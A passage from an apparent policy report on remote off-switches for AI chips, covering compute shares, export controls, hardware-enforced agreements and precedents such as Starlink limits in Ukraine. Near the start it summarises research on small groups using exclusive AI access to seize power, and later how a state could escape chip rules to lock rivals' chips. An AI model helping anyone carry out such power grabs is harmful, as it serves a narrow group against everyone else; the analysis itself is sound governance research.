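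Finally, the controller needs a way to use its lead, such as running more AI systems as workers. Parrack argues that the United States has about nine times China's AI compute and could therefore deploy roughly nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces, even if the two countries' models were equally good. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) similarly treats this extra workforce as more important than a temporary lead in model quality.

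Another use is to have AI systems speed up the development of their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, this possibility is central to the American debate over technology controls. If each generation of AI helps build the next one faster, a lead of a few months could grow. But the lead could disappear once rivals get their chips back if progress slows or they copy the results.

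A coup might require disabling rivals' AI systems for only a few days, so whether rivals could rebuild within a year would matter less to the plotters. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize power by doing the work of soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse to cooperate. They count exclusive access to powerful AI as a main risk factor. An off-switch could briefly create such access by stopping the systems others would use to detect or resist the coup.

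### A government against its own companies

A government that wanted to dominate its domestic AI industry would usually need a favoured developer, because companies own most of the frontier chips. Five American companies hold 71% of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's count. If they had equal shares of about 14% each and the government shut down the chips of four, the favoured company would have all the compute still running among the five and 33% of what was still running worldwide.

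The government would still need some hold over the company it had spared, such as a threat to treat it the same way.

Denial can also be much narrower. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic took two of the company's models offline, while other companies' models remained available and customers could move their work to them. A longer restriction of this kind could change which company leads the industry without reducing the country's total compute.

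### A company against its competitors

Cloud companies gain more from denying compute to a competitor than a remote key holder does, because they can reuse the chips. Suppose a cloud company uses 20 of the world's 100 units of compute itself and rents another 20 to a rival AI developer. If it ends the contract and runs its own work on those machines, it will have 40% of the 100 units. If someone else owned the rival's chips and the company could only switch them off, it would have 25% of the 80 units still running.

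AI developers have already cut off competitors' access to models. In June 2025, Anthropic gave Windsurf, an AI coding tool, only a few days' notice before withdrawing most of its direct access to Claude models. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and an Anthropic co-founder said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf could still get some access through other suppliers. A developer cut off by its cloud company might find another supplier too, but moving a frontier training run takes much longer than rerouting a coding tool's requests, and there may be no other company with enough free chips.

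American competition law only partly restrains companies from cutting off rivals' computing. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court held that even a monopolist can generally choose whom it deals with. The exceptions are narrow, though an established customer has a better chance of winning a case than a new one. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the Court upheld a verdict against a ski company that had stopped offering a profitable joint ticket with a smaller rival.

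A chip designer that held the licence-signing keys could stop far more computing than any one cloud company, but doing so would endanger its business. Its remaining customers would worry about being next and buy other companies' chips as soon as they could. The threat of a shutdown would be more useful to a designer that had become a leading AI developer and no longer depended mainly on chip sales.

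### When one state escapes the rules

Aarne and Petrie describe how an agreement meant to prevent dominance could become a route to it. In one version of their plan, flexHEG chips worldwide enforce a common set of rules. The chips need an update about every three months to keep running, and each update must be signed by every approver, probably a major state or group of states.

Suppose one approving state secretly finds a flaw that lets it free a very large number of its own chips from the rules. It can then veto any change to the rules, so that everyone else stays bound by limits it no longer obeys. If the rules forbid training models above a certain size, for example, it becomes the only state that can train larger ones. Aarne and Petrie warn that this could concentrate power in one state and provoke others into drastic action to stop it.

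The state could increase its advantage by refusing to sign any more updates, since its own chips no longer need them and everyone else's do. If the other states had all installed the last update on the same day, their chips would all lock at once, up to three months after that day. The state could shorten the time between its refusal and the lock to days by waiting to refuse until the current update had almost expired.

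The requirement for unanimous approval makes this possible. It protects each state from rules the others might impose, but it also lets each state stop everyone's chips. A state has a strong reason not to do so as long as its own chips would stop too, but it loses that reason once it has escaped the rules.

Aarne and Petrie suggest letting fewer approvers extend the life of an existing update when the full group cannot agree on a new one. If one signature is enough for an extension, the escaped state can no longer lock anyone else's chips by refusing to sign. But any approver could then secretly keep some of its own chips on the old rules after everyone had agreed to stricter ones. If an extension requires two of three approvers, two of them could refuse together and make demands of the third.

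Other states could also leave the agreement. They would know who had refused to sign, and those able to make chips could start producing unrestricted ones. But production would be slow, and they might not have found the flaw that would unlock their existing chips. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based only on verification would probably be more stable. Under such an agreement, chips prove what they have been running but do not enforce rules, so other states can abandon the limits as soon as they catch someone cheating.

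They also sketch a simple model of two states deciding whether to break an agreement. Suppose a state values winning the AI race at 1.5 times the present balance of power and would have a 75% chance of winning if it broke the agreement first. In the model, even a 10% risk of catastrophe in the renewed race could be enough to make it keep the agreement.

The power to lock others' chips makes breaking the agreement more attractive. If the present balance is worth 1 and both defeat and catastrophe are worth zero, breaking the agreement is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, so the choice is almost even. Counting catastrophe as clearly worse than defeat would favour keeping the agreement. But if locking everyone else's chips raised the chance of winning to 95%, the risk of catastrophe would have to be about 30% to make the choice even again.

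The escape would still be hard to carry out. The state would have to find a flaw that worked on many chips at once and exploit it without inspectors or foreign intelligence agencies noticing. After refusing to sign, it would also have to survive until the other chips locked. During that time, its rivals would know what was coming and could still use their own chips.

### Export controls as selective denial

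The United States already denies computing to Chinese companies selectively, by requiring licences to sell chips rather than to run them. Since October 2022, its export controls have mainly kept new chips from reaching those companies. The controls slow the growth of a rival's compute, whereas an off-switch would reduce the compute it already has.

Chinese developers could still rent advanced chips in other countries. Stanciuc (2026) reported in August, in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, that a US agency was mapping these legal rentals after Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, drew attention to them. The Commerce Department restricted the rentals on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the aim is to undermine the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced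 models on American chips.

The new rule covers data centres anywhere in the world that supply significant computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, so a cloud company cannot avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work over connected sites.

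The rule also reaches chips that are already abroad. A data centre that bought its chips for other customers needs a licence to start supplying more than the threshold to Chinese companies. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions." Commerce can threaten to deny new chips to the owner of a cluster in Malaysia unless the owner cuts off a Chinese customer, even though it cannot turn the cluster off. Commerce will judge licence applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

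The US government now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but it exempts sales to buyers whose ultimate headquarters are in the United States if the exporter files certain reports. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can. The Commerce Department also warned that it might restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion of export controls, or make it harder for them to buy chips.

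In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. According to Morrison Foerster, the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies. A government can usually deny compute to one rival more easily than to everyone, because it needs other countries to help enforce the restrictions.

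Even the new rule has a large gap. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services are helping these models spread. The rule restricts computing supplied to or for Chinese companies, so an American firm that runs a Chinese model for its own customers probably falls outside it.

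### How far the controls have slowed China

The United States has much more AI compute than China. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that the United States had about 75% of the advanced chips suited to AI development in 2024, while China had about 15%. It also tentatively estimated that the controls raised the cost of compute for Chinese companies by 60%. In November 2026, Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the United States had roughly seven times China's compute, somewhat below Parrack's figure of nine.

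The lead in models is much smaller. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models take to match the scores of earlier proprietary ones. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The comparison covers only released models, so it misses any lead that American developers have in unreleased ones. Wang puts Chinese laboratories six to nine months behind the leading American ones.

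An advantage of seven or nine to one in compute has therefore produced a lead of three to nine months, partly because no American developer controls the whole national advantage. In Parrack's comparison, the advantage falls from nine to one between the countries to 3.5 to one between two leading laboratories, and to 1.9 to one in research speed. In this respect, a government that pooled its companies' clusters could gain more than one that only tightened its export controls, though pooling them would be seizure.

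Chinese developers have also adapted to export controls. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia's H800, a chip that met the export limits of the time, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). The paper suggests that the controls may have made open models more valuable, because users unsure of access to proprietary systems could run and improve open ones locally. The researcher Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that China's AI industry had concentrated on efficiency and practical uses partly because it lacked large-scale compute and capital.

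Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls, and the controls are not the only cause of the shortage. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* also cites limited capital, particularly at start-ups. Beijing has also turned away chips that Washington was willing to sell. According to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed in April 2026 that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China because the Chinese government would not let companies buy them.

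China already wanted to depend less on American hardware, and being denied access to it has given China more reason to do so. Eye on China reports that the country's self-sufficiency in AI chips rose from below 10% in 2020 to 41% in 2025. That figure measures the domestic share of the chips China uses, so it doesn't show that China has enough of them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that importing three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028.

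This makes both sides of the policy debate partly right. The Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* defends the export controls but accepts that Chinese laboratories have built globally competitive models with a fraction of the compute. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* compares them with the West's Cold War export controls, which delayed the other side in acquiring technology but did not stop it.

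The effect could grow as clusters get larger. RAND calculated in 2025 that China might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s, and that the Huawei chips would use more energy and make the work harder to distribute. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported in November 2026 that American AI companies were restricting their Chinese rivals at the same time as the government was. One target is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. The November rule is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect.

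A sudden and much deeper cut in compute could slow rivals more than export controls have. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimated how many past improvements in AI methods researchers could still have discovered under various compute limits. It found that such limits would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls were unlikely to slow it in rival states. Limits of 1% to 10% of the compute that developers used to train frontier models in 2025 might slow it, however. An off-switch that stopped 90% to 99% of a frontier developer's chips would impose a cut of that size.

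## How much of the world's AI computing a switch would reach

An off-switch could cut a rival's computing that deeply only if nearly all of the rival's chips had one. Nvidia says its GPUs have no kill switches, so coverage would start near zero and grow as makers sold new chips with the switch or added it to old ones through updates.

### Waiting for new chips to replace old ones

Petrie and Aarne estimate that AI chips with controls built into the hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace ordinary chips in frontier AI development, from the day designers start work on them. Designers would need one to four years to add the controls to all the leading chips. This is a rough guess, because Nvidia does not publish its design schedules. The new chips would then need another 2.7 to 3.9 years on the market before the previous generation stopped being useful at the frontier. If the leading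 designers all started in January 2027, the new chips would displace ordinary ones between autumn 2030 and late 2034.

A different measure gives a similar figure for the second stage. In Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the median time from a leading chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it is 3.9 years.

Older chips' share of the world's AI compute shrinks mainly because so many new chips are added. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total capacity grew at that rate and nobody scrapped a chip, the chips installed before controlled chips went on sale would supply 40% of the world's compute after one year, 16% after two years and 6% after three. Slower growth would make their share fall more slowly.

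The old chips would still work. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google held about 5 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Anyone who gathered a twentieth of them would have a bigger cluster than any single site had in May 2026. Replacement would keep uncontrolled chips from competing at the frontier, but people could still use them for anything today's clusters can do.

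### Updating chips already in use

Petrie thought a firmware update could add a licence check to existing chips within a year, which would avoid most of this delay. But a chip would get the check only if its owner installed the update. Some chips store the lowest firmware version they will accept, which prevents owners from going back to an older version after an update but doesn't force them to install the update in the first place.

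Nvidia could press owners to install the update by requiring it for new software, repairs or further purchases. This would work on a cloud company that buys more chips every quarter, but it would hardly affect a smuggler, who can't count on Nvidia's support anyway. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute, so the update could miss many of the chips it was meant for.

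Some owners might also defeat the update after installing it. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack in which someone replaces the firmware and then disturbs the chip's voltage just as it checks the firmware's signature. A chip without protection against this can accept the replacement as validly signed.

Petrie and Aarne think that fitting guarantee processors to existing machines might be especially useful in countries barred from buying Nvidia's newest chips. But the owners would have to let someone install the device, so this approach suits a treaty better than a campaign against smuggling.

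### Which designers would have to take part

Nvidia accounted for about half of the AI chips that the five largest designers had sold by the end of 2025, and for over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use, by Epoch AI's estimate. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* lists each designer's shipments for the last quarter of 2025.

| Designer | Compute shipped, in H100 equivalents | Share (rounded) |
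|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 66% |
| Google | 976,000 | 22% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% |

These figures compare the chips' peak speeds, which may differ from their speeds in real work.

Google's shipments have grown quickly since then. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100 equivalents of compute in the third quarter of 2026. That is double its second-quarter total and about double Google's figure for the end of 2025. But at 2.5-fold growth a year, the whole market would also have doubled since the end of 2025, so Google's share may have changed little.

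Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia soon. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect it to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's, and suggests this could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips.

The next table combines the designers' shares with the growth rate above. It assumes that the shares stay constant and no buyer avoids the controlled chips. It counts years from the first sale, so it excludes the one to four years of design work before that.

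| Designers that build in a switch | Share of world compute after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 39% | 55% | 61% |
| Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon | 58% | 82% | 91% |
| All five | 60% | 84% | 94% |

If only Nvidia took part, the switch could never reach more than about two-thirds of the world's AI computing, however long the controller waited. Adding Google would increase coverage more than adding the other three designers combined.

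### Where the chips are

Epoch AI estimated from customs records that 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China (including the chips China makes itself), and about 18% in the rest of the world. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report, 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China had about 18% of the chips by number, but many were slower models.

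Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or computing rented abroad. By then Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed, so a switch in every Nvidia chip would miss a large part of China's compute.

A government may have influence over a chip because the chip is on its territory or because the company behind it has its headquarters there. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) shows that a country can have many more connections of one kind than the other. Liu and Turobov link Swiss-based companies to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of the recorded activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four positions, while its companies hold one. They caution that neither kind of connection is enough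 to establish government control.

Control of an off-switch depends more on where the chip's designer is headquartered than on where the chip is located, and the reverse is true of seizure. The United States has authority over four of the five largest chip designers, and China has authority over the fifth. Malaysia has no such company to command, but it could cut power to a foreign-owned data centre on its soil or send officials to occupy it.

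### China and the H20

China objected to remote control of AI chips before any American law required it. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The Trump administration had allowed H20 sales to resume about two weeks earlier.

CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips* reported that China's regulator wanted Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor safety risks" and hand over supporting documents. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. The regulator's notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and American experts' view that tracking and remote shutdown technology was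 already mature. The Chip Security Act was still a bill, so a proposal alone had made a major buyer suspicious of chips already on sale.

Beijing has since rationed American chips. In July 2026 it told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy some of Nvidia's faster H200s, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Each company had to state how many it wanted and why, and the total might be below 200,000. In Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026), analysts said Beijing wanted temporary relief from a shortage of training compute and still aimed for self-sufficiency.

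ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each company's American-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside mainland China. Two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) said that by November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so this stockpile has nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China.

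Fear of a hidden switch cannot explain all of this. AsiaOne attributes the delay to Beijing's reluctance to rely more on American technology, which would remain even if everyone agreed the chips had no backdoors. Beijing also wants to protect its own chip industry. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says Beijing has used earlier export controls to justify large investments in domestic chip companies such as Biren and Moore Threads, and would probably use even limited tracking requirements the same way.

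Avoiding American chips leaves China with less computing power. Its technology companies want the H200s but must do without them while the chips remain in Hong Kong. Beijing appears willing to accept this loss now to reduce its exposure to a possible cut-off later. China has also struggled to end its reliance on foreign suppliers. According to CSIS, Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies.

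### Whether allies would buy chips with a switch

In *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues that even close American allies would object to chips the US government could shut down. He points out that Washington itself worries about Chinese control over technology used in the United States. Customers would gain nothing from the switch, so he expects it to make American chips less competitive and raise the cost of computing worldwide.

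CSIS expects chipmakers in Europe and Israel to present themselves as neutral suppliers. It says American chipmakers worry less about the technical burden of built-in controls than about losing markets where governments want independence.

Both arguments are predictions, and they are weaker in the short run because buyers lack alternatives. Four of the five largest AI chip designers are American, and a country that turned to Huawei would depend on Beijing instead. CSIS estimates that designing a leading AI chip costs more than $500 million, and a new designer would probably still need TSMC to make it. TSMC makes Rhea1, a general-purpose processor that the French company SiPearl designed with European Union support.

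Buyers also accept unwelcome conditions when chips are scarce, as with Nvidia's location tool. A switch is a bigger demand than a location report, but buyers might accept it if Nvidia stopped selling chips without one.

Suppose the best uncontrolled chips give a buyer 30% less computing for the same money, and the buyer sees a 5% chance that a foreign government will shut down the controlled ones. The controlled chips still provide more computing on average, 95 units against 70. A company would probably buy them. A defence ministry might not, because a shutdown would be most likely in a crisis, when the ministry most needed the computing. Allies might therefore use controlled chips for ordinary business and keep a smaller, uncontrolled cluster for the armed forces and essential services.

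American customers could reduce a switch's reach the most. Google and Amazon could make more of their own chips if Nvidia's came with a switch they disliked. If every buyer outside the United States and China refused controlled chips, that would reduce the switch's reach by about 18% of the world's compute, which is less than Google's share of new shipments.

Many countries have no real choice of chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found public cloud data centres with GPUs in only 30 countries. Users elsewhere mostly rent computing from abroad, so a switch that shut down chips there could cut them off even if their own country had no controlled chips. Gomes sees open-weight models as one of the main ways for poorer countries to gain some independence. Smaller versions of these models run on conventional servers, which a switch in AI chips would not affect, but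 those servers cannot train a frontier model.

### Trust and reach

Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would ordinarily tolerate a 1–2% increase in costs from flexHEG, 5% if regulation required it and 20% if leaders strongly supported it. Even a cheap switch would reach little of the world's AI computing if buyers distrusted whoever controlled it.

Distrust would also change whom the switch could stop. In a hypothetical case, the four American designers all build in a switch controlled by the US government, and the new chips have replaced the old ones. The world has 100 units of compute, with 72 in the United States, 10 in China and 18 elsewhere. If China changes entirely to its own chips and everyone else accepts the switch, the switch reaches 90 units, 80% of them in the United States. If buyers elsewhere refuse too, it reaches only the 72 American units. Congress would have approved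 the switch to restrain China, but it would mainly give the US government power over American companies.

If China and the other buyers trusted controlled chips enough to use them, the switch could eventually stop nearly all frontier computing, which would make sole control of the switch far more valuable. Rivals would have to rely on any uncontrolled chips they had kept. If all five designers had taken part, those chips would supply about 6% of the world's compute after three years of growth at the current rate.

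## What other remotely controlled technologies show

Nobody is publicly known to have used a built-in switch to stop AI chips, so buyers cannot judge the holder of such a switch by past behaviour. But companies and governments can already stop or weaken satellite links, software, internet networks and machinery that other people depend on, and some have used that power for purposes very different from the original one.

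| Technology | Who can stop or weaken it | Why the control existed | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink and Starshield satellite internet | SpaceX and the US government | Running a satellite network | Limits on Ukrainian military operations | Strong for October 2026, though officials dispute who gave the order; anonymous sources for 2022 |
| Microsoft's business software | Microsoft | Managing customers' accounts | An Indian oil refiner lost service | Confirmed |
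| National internet networks | Governments, through network operators | Running the networks | Hundreds of shutdowns a year | Confirmed |
| John Deere farm machines | The maker or the dealer | Remote servicing and tracking | Stolen machines would not start | One unnamed source |
| ASML chipmaking machines in Taiwan | ASML and TSMC | Unclear | No known use | Reported capability only |
| Civilian GPS signals | US Department of Defense | Keeping accurate positions from enemies | About ten years of use, then none | Confirmed |

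These cases can't show how often holders misuse remote controls, because we only have cases that reporters or officials wrote about. Holders who never use a control don't make the news, and those who use one quietly may not either. None of these technologies is as central to economic and military power as frontier compute could become, so holders might be much more tempted to misuse an off-switch for AI chips. All six cases also concern denial, so they offer no evidence about taking over someone else's machines remotely.

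### Satellite internet in Ukraine

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, runs the Starlink satellite internet service and can decide where its terminals connect. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, SpaceX supplied Ukraine with thousands of terminals, and the Ukrainian armed forces came to rely on the service.

In September 2022, Musk told a senior engineer in California to cut Starlink coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to recapture, according to a Reuters investigation carried in Deccan Herald's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory* (2025). Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals, according to Brovko's summary of the investigation for the Ukrainian outlet Babel. Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine's Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025) reported that surveillance drones went dark and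 artillery units lost a link they used for aiming. The blackout disrupted a plan to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav, though Ukraine later retook the town. Ukrainian officials made panicked calls to the Pentagon and got few explanations, according to the Reuters text in The Asian Age (2025).

Reuters based its account of Musk's order on three unnamed people, and SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Reuters distinguished the order from a better-known story about Crimea. Walter Isaacson, Musk's biographer, first wrote that Musk had ordered coverage there disabled, then corrected this to say that coverage had never been on and Musk had refused to extend it. If AI chips ran on expiring licences, there would be little difference between cutting someone off and declining to renew their licence.

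In March 2025 Musk promised never to disconnect Ukraine from Starlink, but by 2026 many Ukrainian drones depended on Starshield, a military version SpaceX developed for the US government. During the night of 13 October 2026, Starshield terminals began to disconnect when they moved quickly. The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions* described drones losing their connection for 10 to 20 seconds at only 110 to 120 km/h. Pilots could slow down to keep the link, but this made the drones easier for Russian forces to hit. Ukraine had received no warning, and its troops cancelled missions.

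Within two days the terminals worked again at up to 160 km/h, and Ukrainian officials said the cap ended on 24 October. The cap was back by 12 November, according to Euronews' *Starlink restrictions in Ukraine are back, Zelenskyy says* (2026). *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reports that two soldiers said four days later that it was still in place, and that it roughly halved the speed of some of Ukraine's most-used drones. SpaceX told the Ukrainians there were no restrictions and blamed a technical issue.

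It is still disputed who ordered the October limits. Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the Defense Department's leaders had received a message from inside the White House that Ukraine's service needed to be slowed (The Straits Times, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, 2026). Another senior official said the president had made no such request. Musk said that the US government owned and controlled Starshield, and that the military and ultimately the president decided on any limits. Administration officials told Axios that the government did not control SpaceX and had ordered nothing. But Vice President JD Vance hinted that the White House had coordinated with Musk (ABC News, *Ukraine disputes Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms of service*, 2026). A month later, US senators were still demanding to know who was responsible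 (Bellini, *Starshield speed limits return in Ukraine*, 2026).

Responsibility would be similarly divided if a chipmaker held the licence-signing key and a government told it when to sign. Each could blame the other, and a chip owner would struggle to work out whom to sue. The speed cap also resembles the graded slowdowns that Ma and Forzani designed for AI chips. The drones kept flying, and SpaceX could plausibly attribute the trouble to a fault.

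The timing suggests that the restrictions were meant to put pressure on Kyiv. On 9 October, American envoys had told Ukrainian officials that Washington was frustrated by Ukraine's continued strikes on Russian oil refineries. US officials had also threatened to stop sharing intelligence about Russian missile launches. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to President Volodymyr Zelensky, said the restrictions could not be a coincidence. Nobody has published an order that gives this reason, but if it is correct, whoever controlled the technology restricted access to influence how a partner used its own weapons.

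Ukraine had itself benefited from SpaceX's control over the network. Earlier in 2026, the company blocked unauthorized use by Russian forces after Ukrainian officials reported Starlink terminals on Russian attack drones. Civilian terminals in Ukraine already stopped working above 70 to 90 km/h, according to Beskrestnov, and did not work in Russia at all. A country that welcomes remote limits on its enemy's equipment may still be vulnerable to similar limits on its own.

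### Microsoft and an Indian refiner

On 18 July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian company in which the Russian oil firm Rosneft holds 49.13%. S&P Global reported that Nayara has about 8% of India's refining capacity and 7% of its filling stations. Microsoft suspended its services to the company within ten days of the sanctions.

An EU sanction led Microsoft, an American company, to suspend services to Nayara, an Indian refiner. Microsoft could do this because it runs customers' accounts as part of its ordinary business. According to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025), Nayara said it could no longer reach its own data or use products it had fully paid for, and complained that Microsoft had acted on a "unilateral interpretation" of the EU's rules. India had imposed no such sanctions, but Microsoft does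 a great deal of business in Europe and had reason to be cautious.

Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored service two days after the court issued a notice and before the hearing, according to WorldECR (2025). The court then closed the case without deciding whether the suspension was lawful, leaving Nayara free to return if the problem recurred. Nayara had to reduce output at its refinery, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributed this to a lack of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts.

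The lawsuit seems to have worked because Microsoft wanted to keep its business in India. A spokesperson told The Free Press Journal (*Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*) that the company was committed to its customers there. A chip owner might get a similar result by suing a licence authorizer with offices and customers in the owner's country. The owner could expect much less from suing a foreign ministry that held the signing key itself, because courts generally have little power over another state's official acts.

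### Governments and the internet

Network operators need to be able to turn off parts of their networks, if only for repairs. Governments have ordered them to do so for political reasons. In January 2011, during mass protests, Egypt's main internet providers went offline within minutes of one another and stayed off for about five days.

Such shutdowns are now common. In *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025*, the digital-rights group Access Now reports that it and its partners documented 313 of them in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. The total includes both blocks on individual communication services and complete blackouts. Media Rights Agenda's *AccessNow, #KeepItOn Coalition Releases Report on Devastating 2025 Internet shutdowns* reports that conflict was the most common trigger for the third year in a row and that Myanmar had the most shutdowns for the second year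 in a row. Only 28 countries had shutdowns in 2016. The Wire's *India, Asia Pacific and the surge of internet shutdowns in 2025* lists the United States, Lithuania and five other countries as new in 2025, so the practice is not confined to dictatorships.

Some of the recorded increase may come from closer monitoring. *Rising repression meets global resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) reports that the campaign behind the figures grew from about 70 organizations in 2016 to more than 366 now. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, uses a different method and finds far fewer cases. Its *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019–2025* records 916 shutdowns in 61 countries over seven years, about 131 a year, with India responsible for almost half. Even by the lower count, governments use this power routinely.

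By the Internet Society's count, 70.8% of internet shutdowns lasted a day or less and 95.4% ended within 30 days. Officials often seem to want a brief interruption, perhaps for the length of a protest or an election. Expiring chip licences would suit that poorly because they take days to run out, though an official could stop renewing them before a planned crackdown.

The networks also show how controls built for maintenance can become a standard tool of government without anyone building a special switch. The operator already has the controls and usually needs a government licence to stay in business. Cloud companies are in a similar position because they need permits, power connections and public contracts.

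### The stolen harvesters

In spring 2022, Russian troops in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol took 27 machines, worth almost $5 million, from Agrotek, a John Deere farm equipment dealer. They sent some of the machines about 700 miles to Chechnya, but the new holders could not use them because they had been locked remotely, according to CNN's *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine* (Fylyppov and Lister).

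According to the trade magazine Farm Equipment, the dealer's contacts tracked the machines to the village of Zakhan Yurt through their GPS equipment, which was fitted to help with farming and servicing. Locking stolen machines was close to the system's normal uses, and most owners would want it used that way.

The remote locking of John Deere machines stolen in Ukraine is the clearest example here of denial defeating a seizure, but the evidence is thin. DW pointed out that CNN relied on a single unnamed Ukrainian businessman. The Drive's *John Deere tractors stolen by Russia in Ukraine remotely disabled* noted that none of the reports identified who had locked the machines, so it was unclear who else could have been locked out in the same way.

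The businessman also told CNN that the thieves had apparently found consultants in Russia to get around the lock, and that they could still sell the machines for parts. A lock on captured AI chips could keep them idle for as long as the fighting lasted, even if a laboratory eventually defeated it.

### Chipmaking machines in Taiwan

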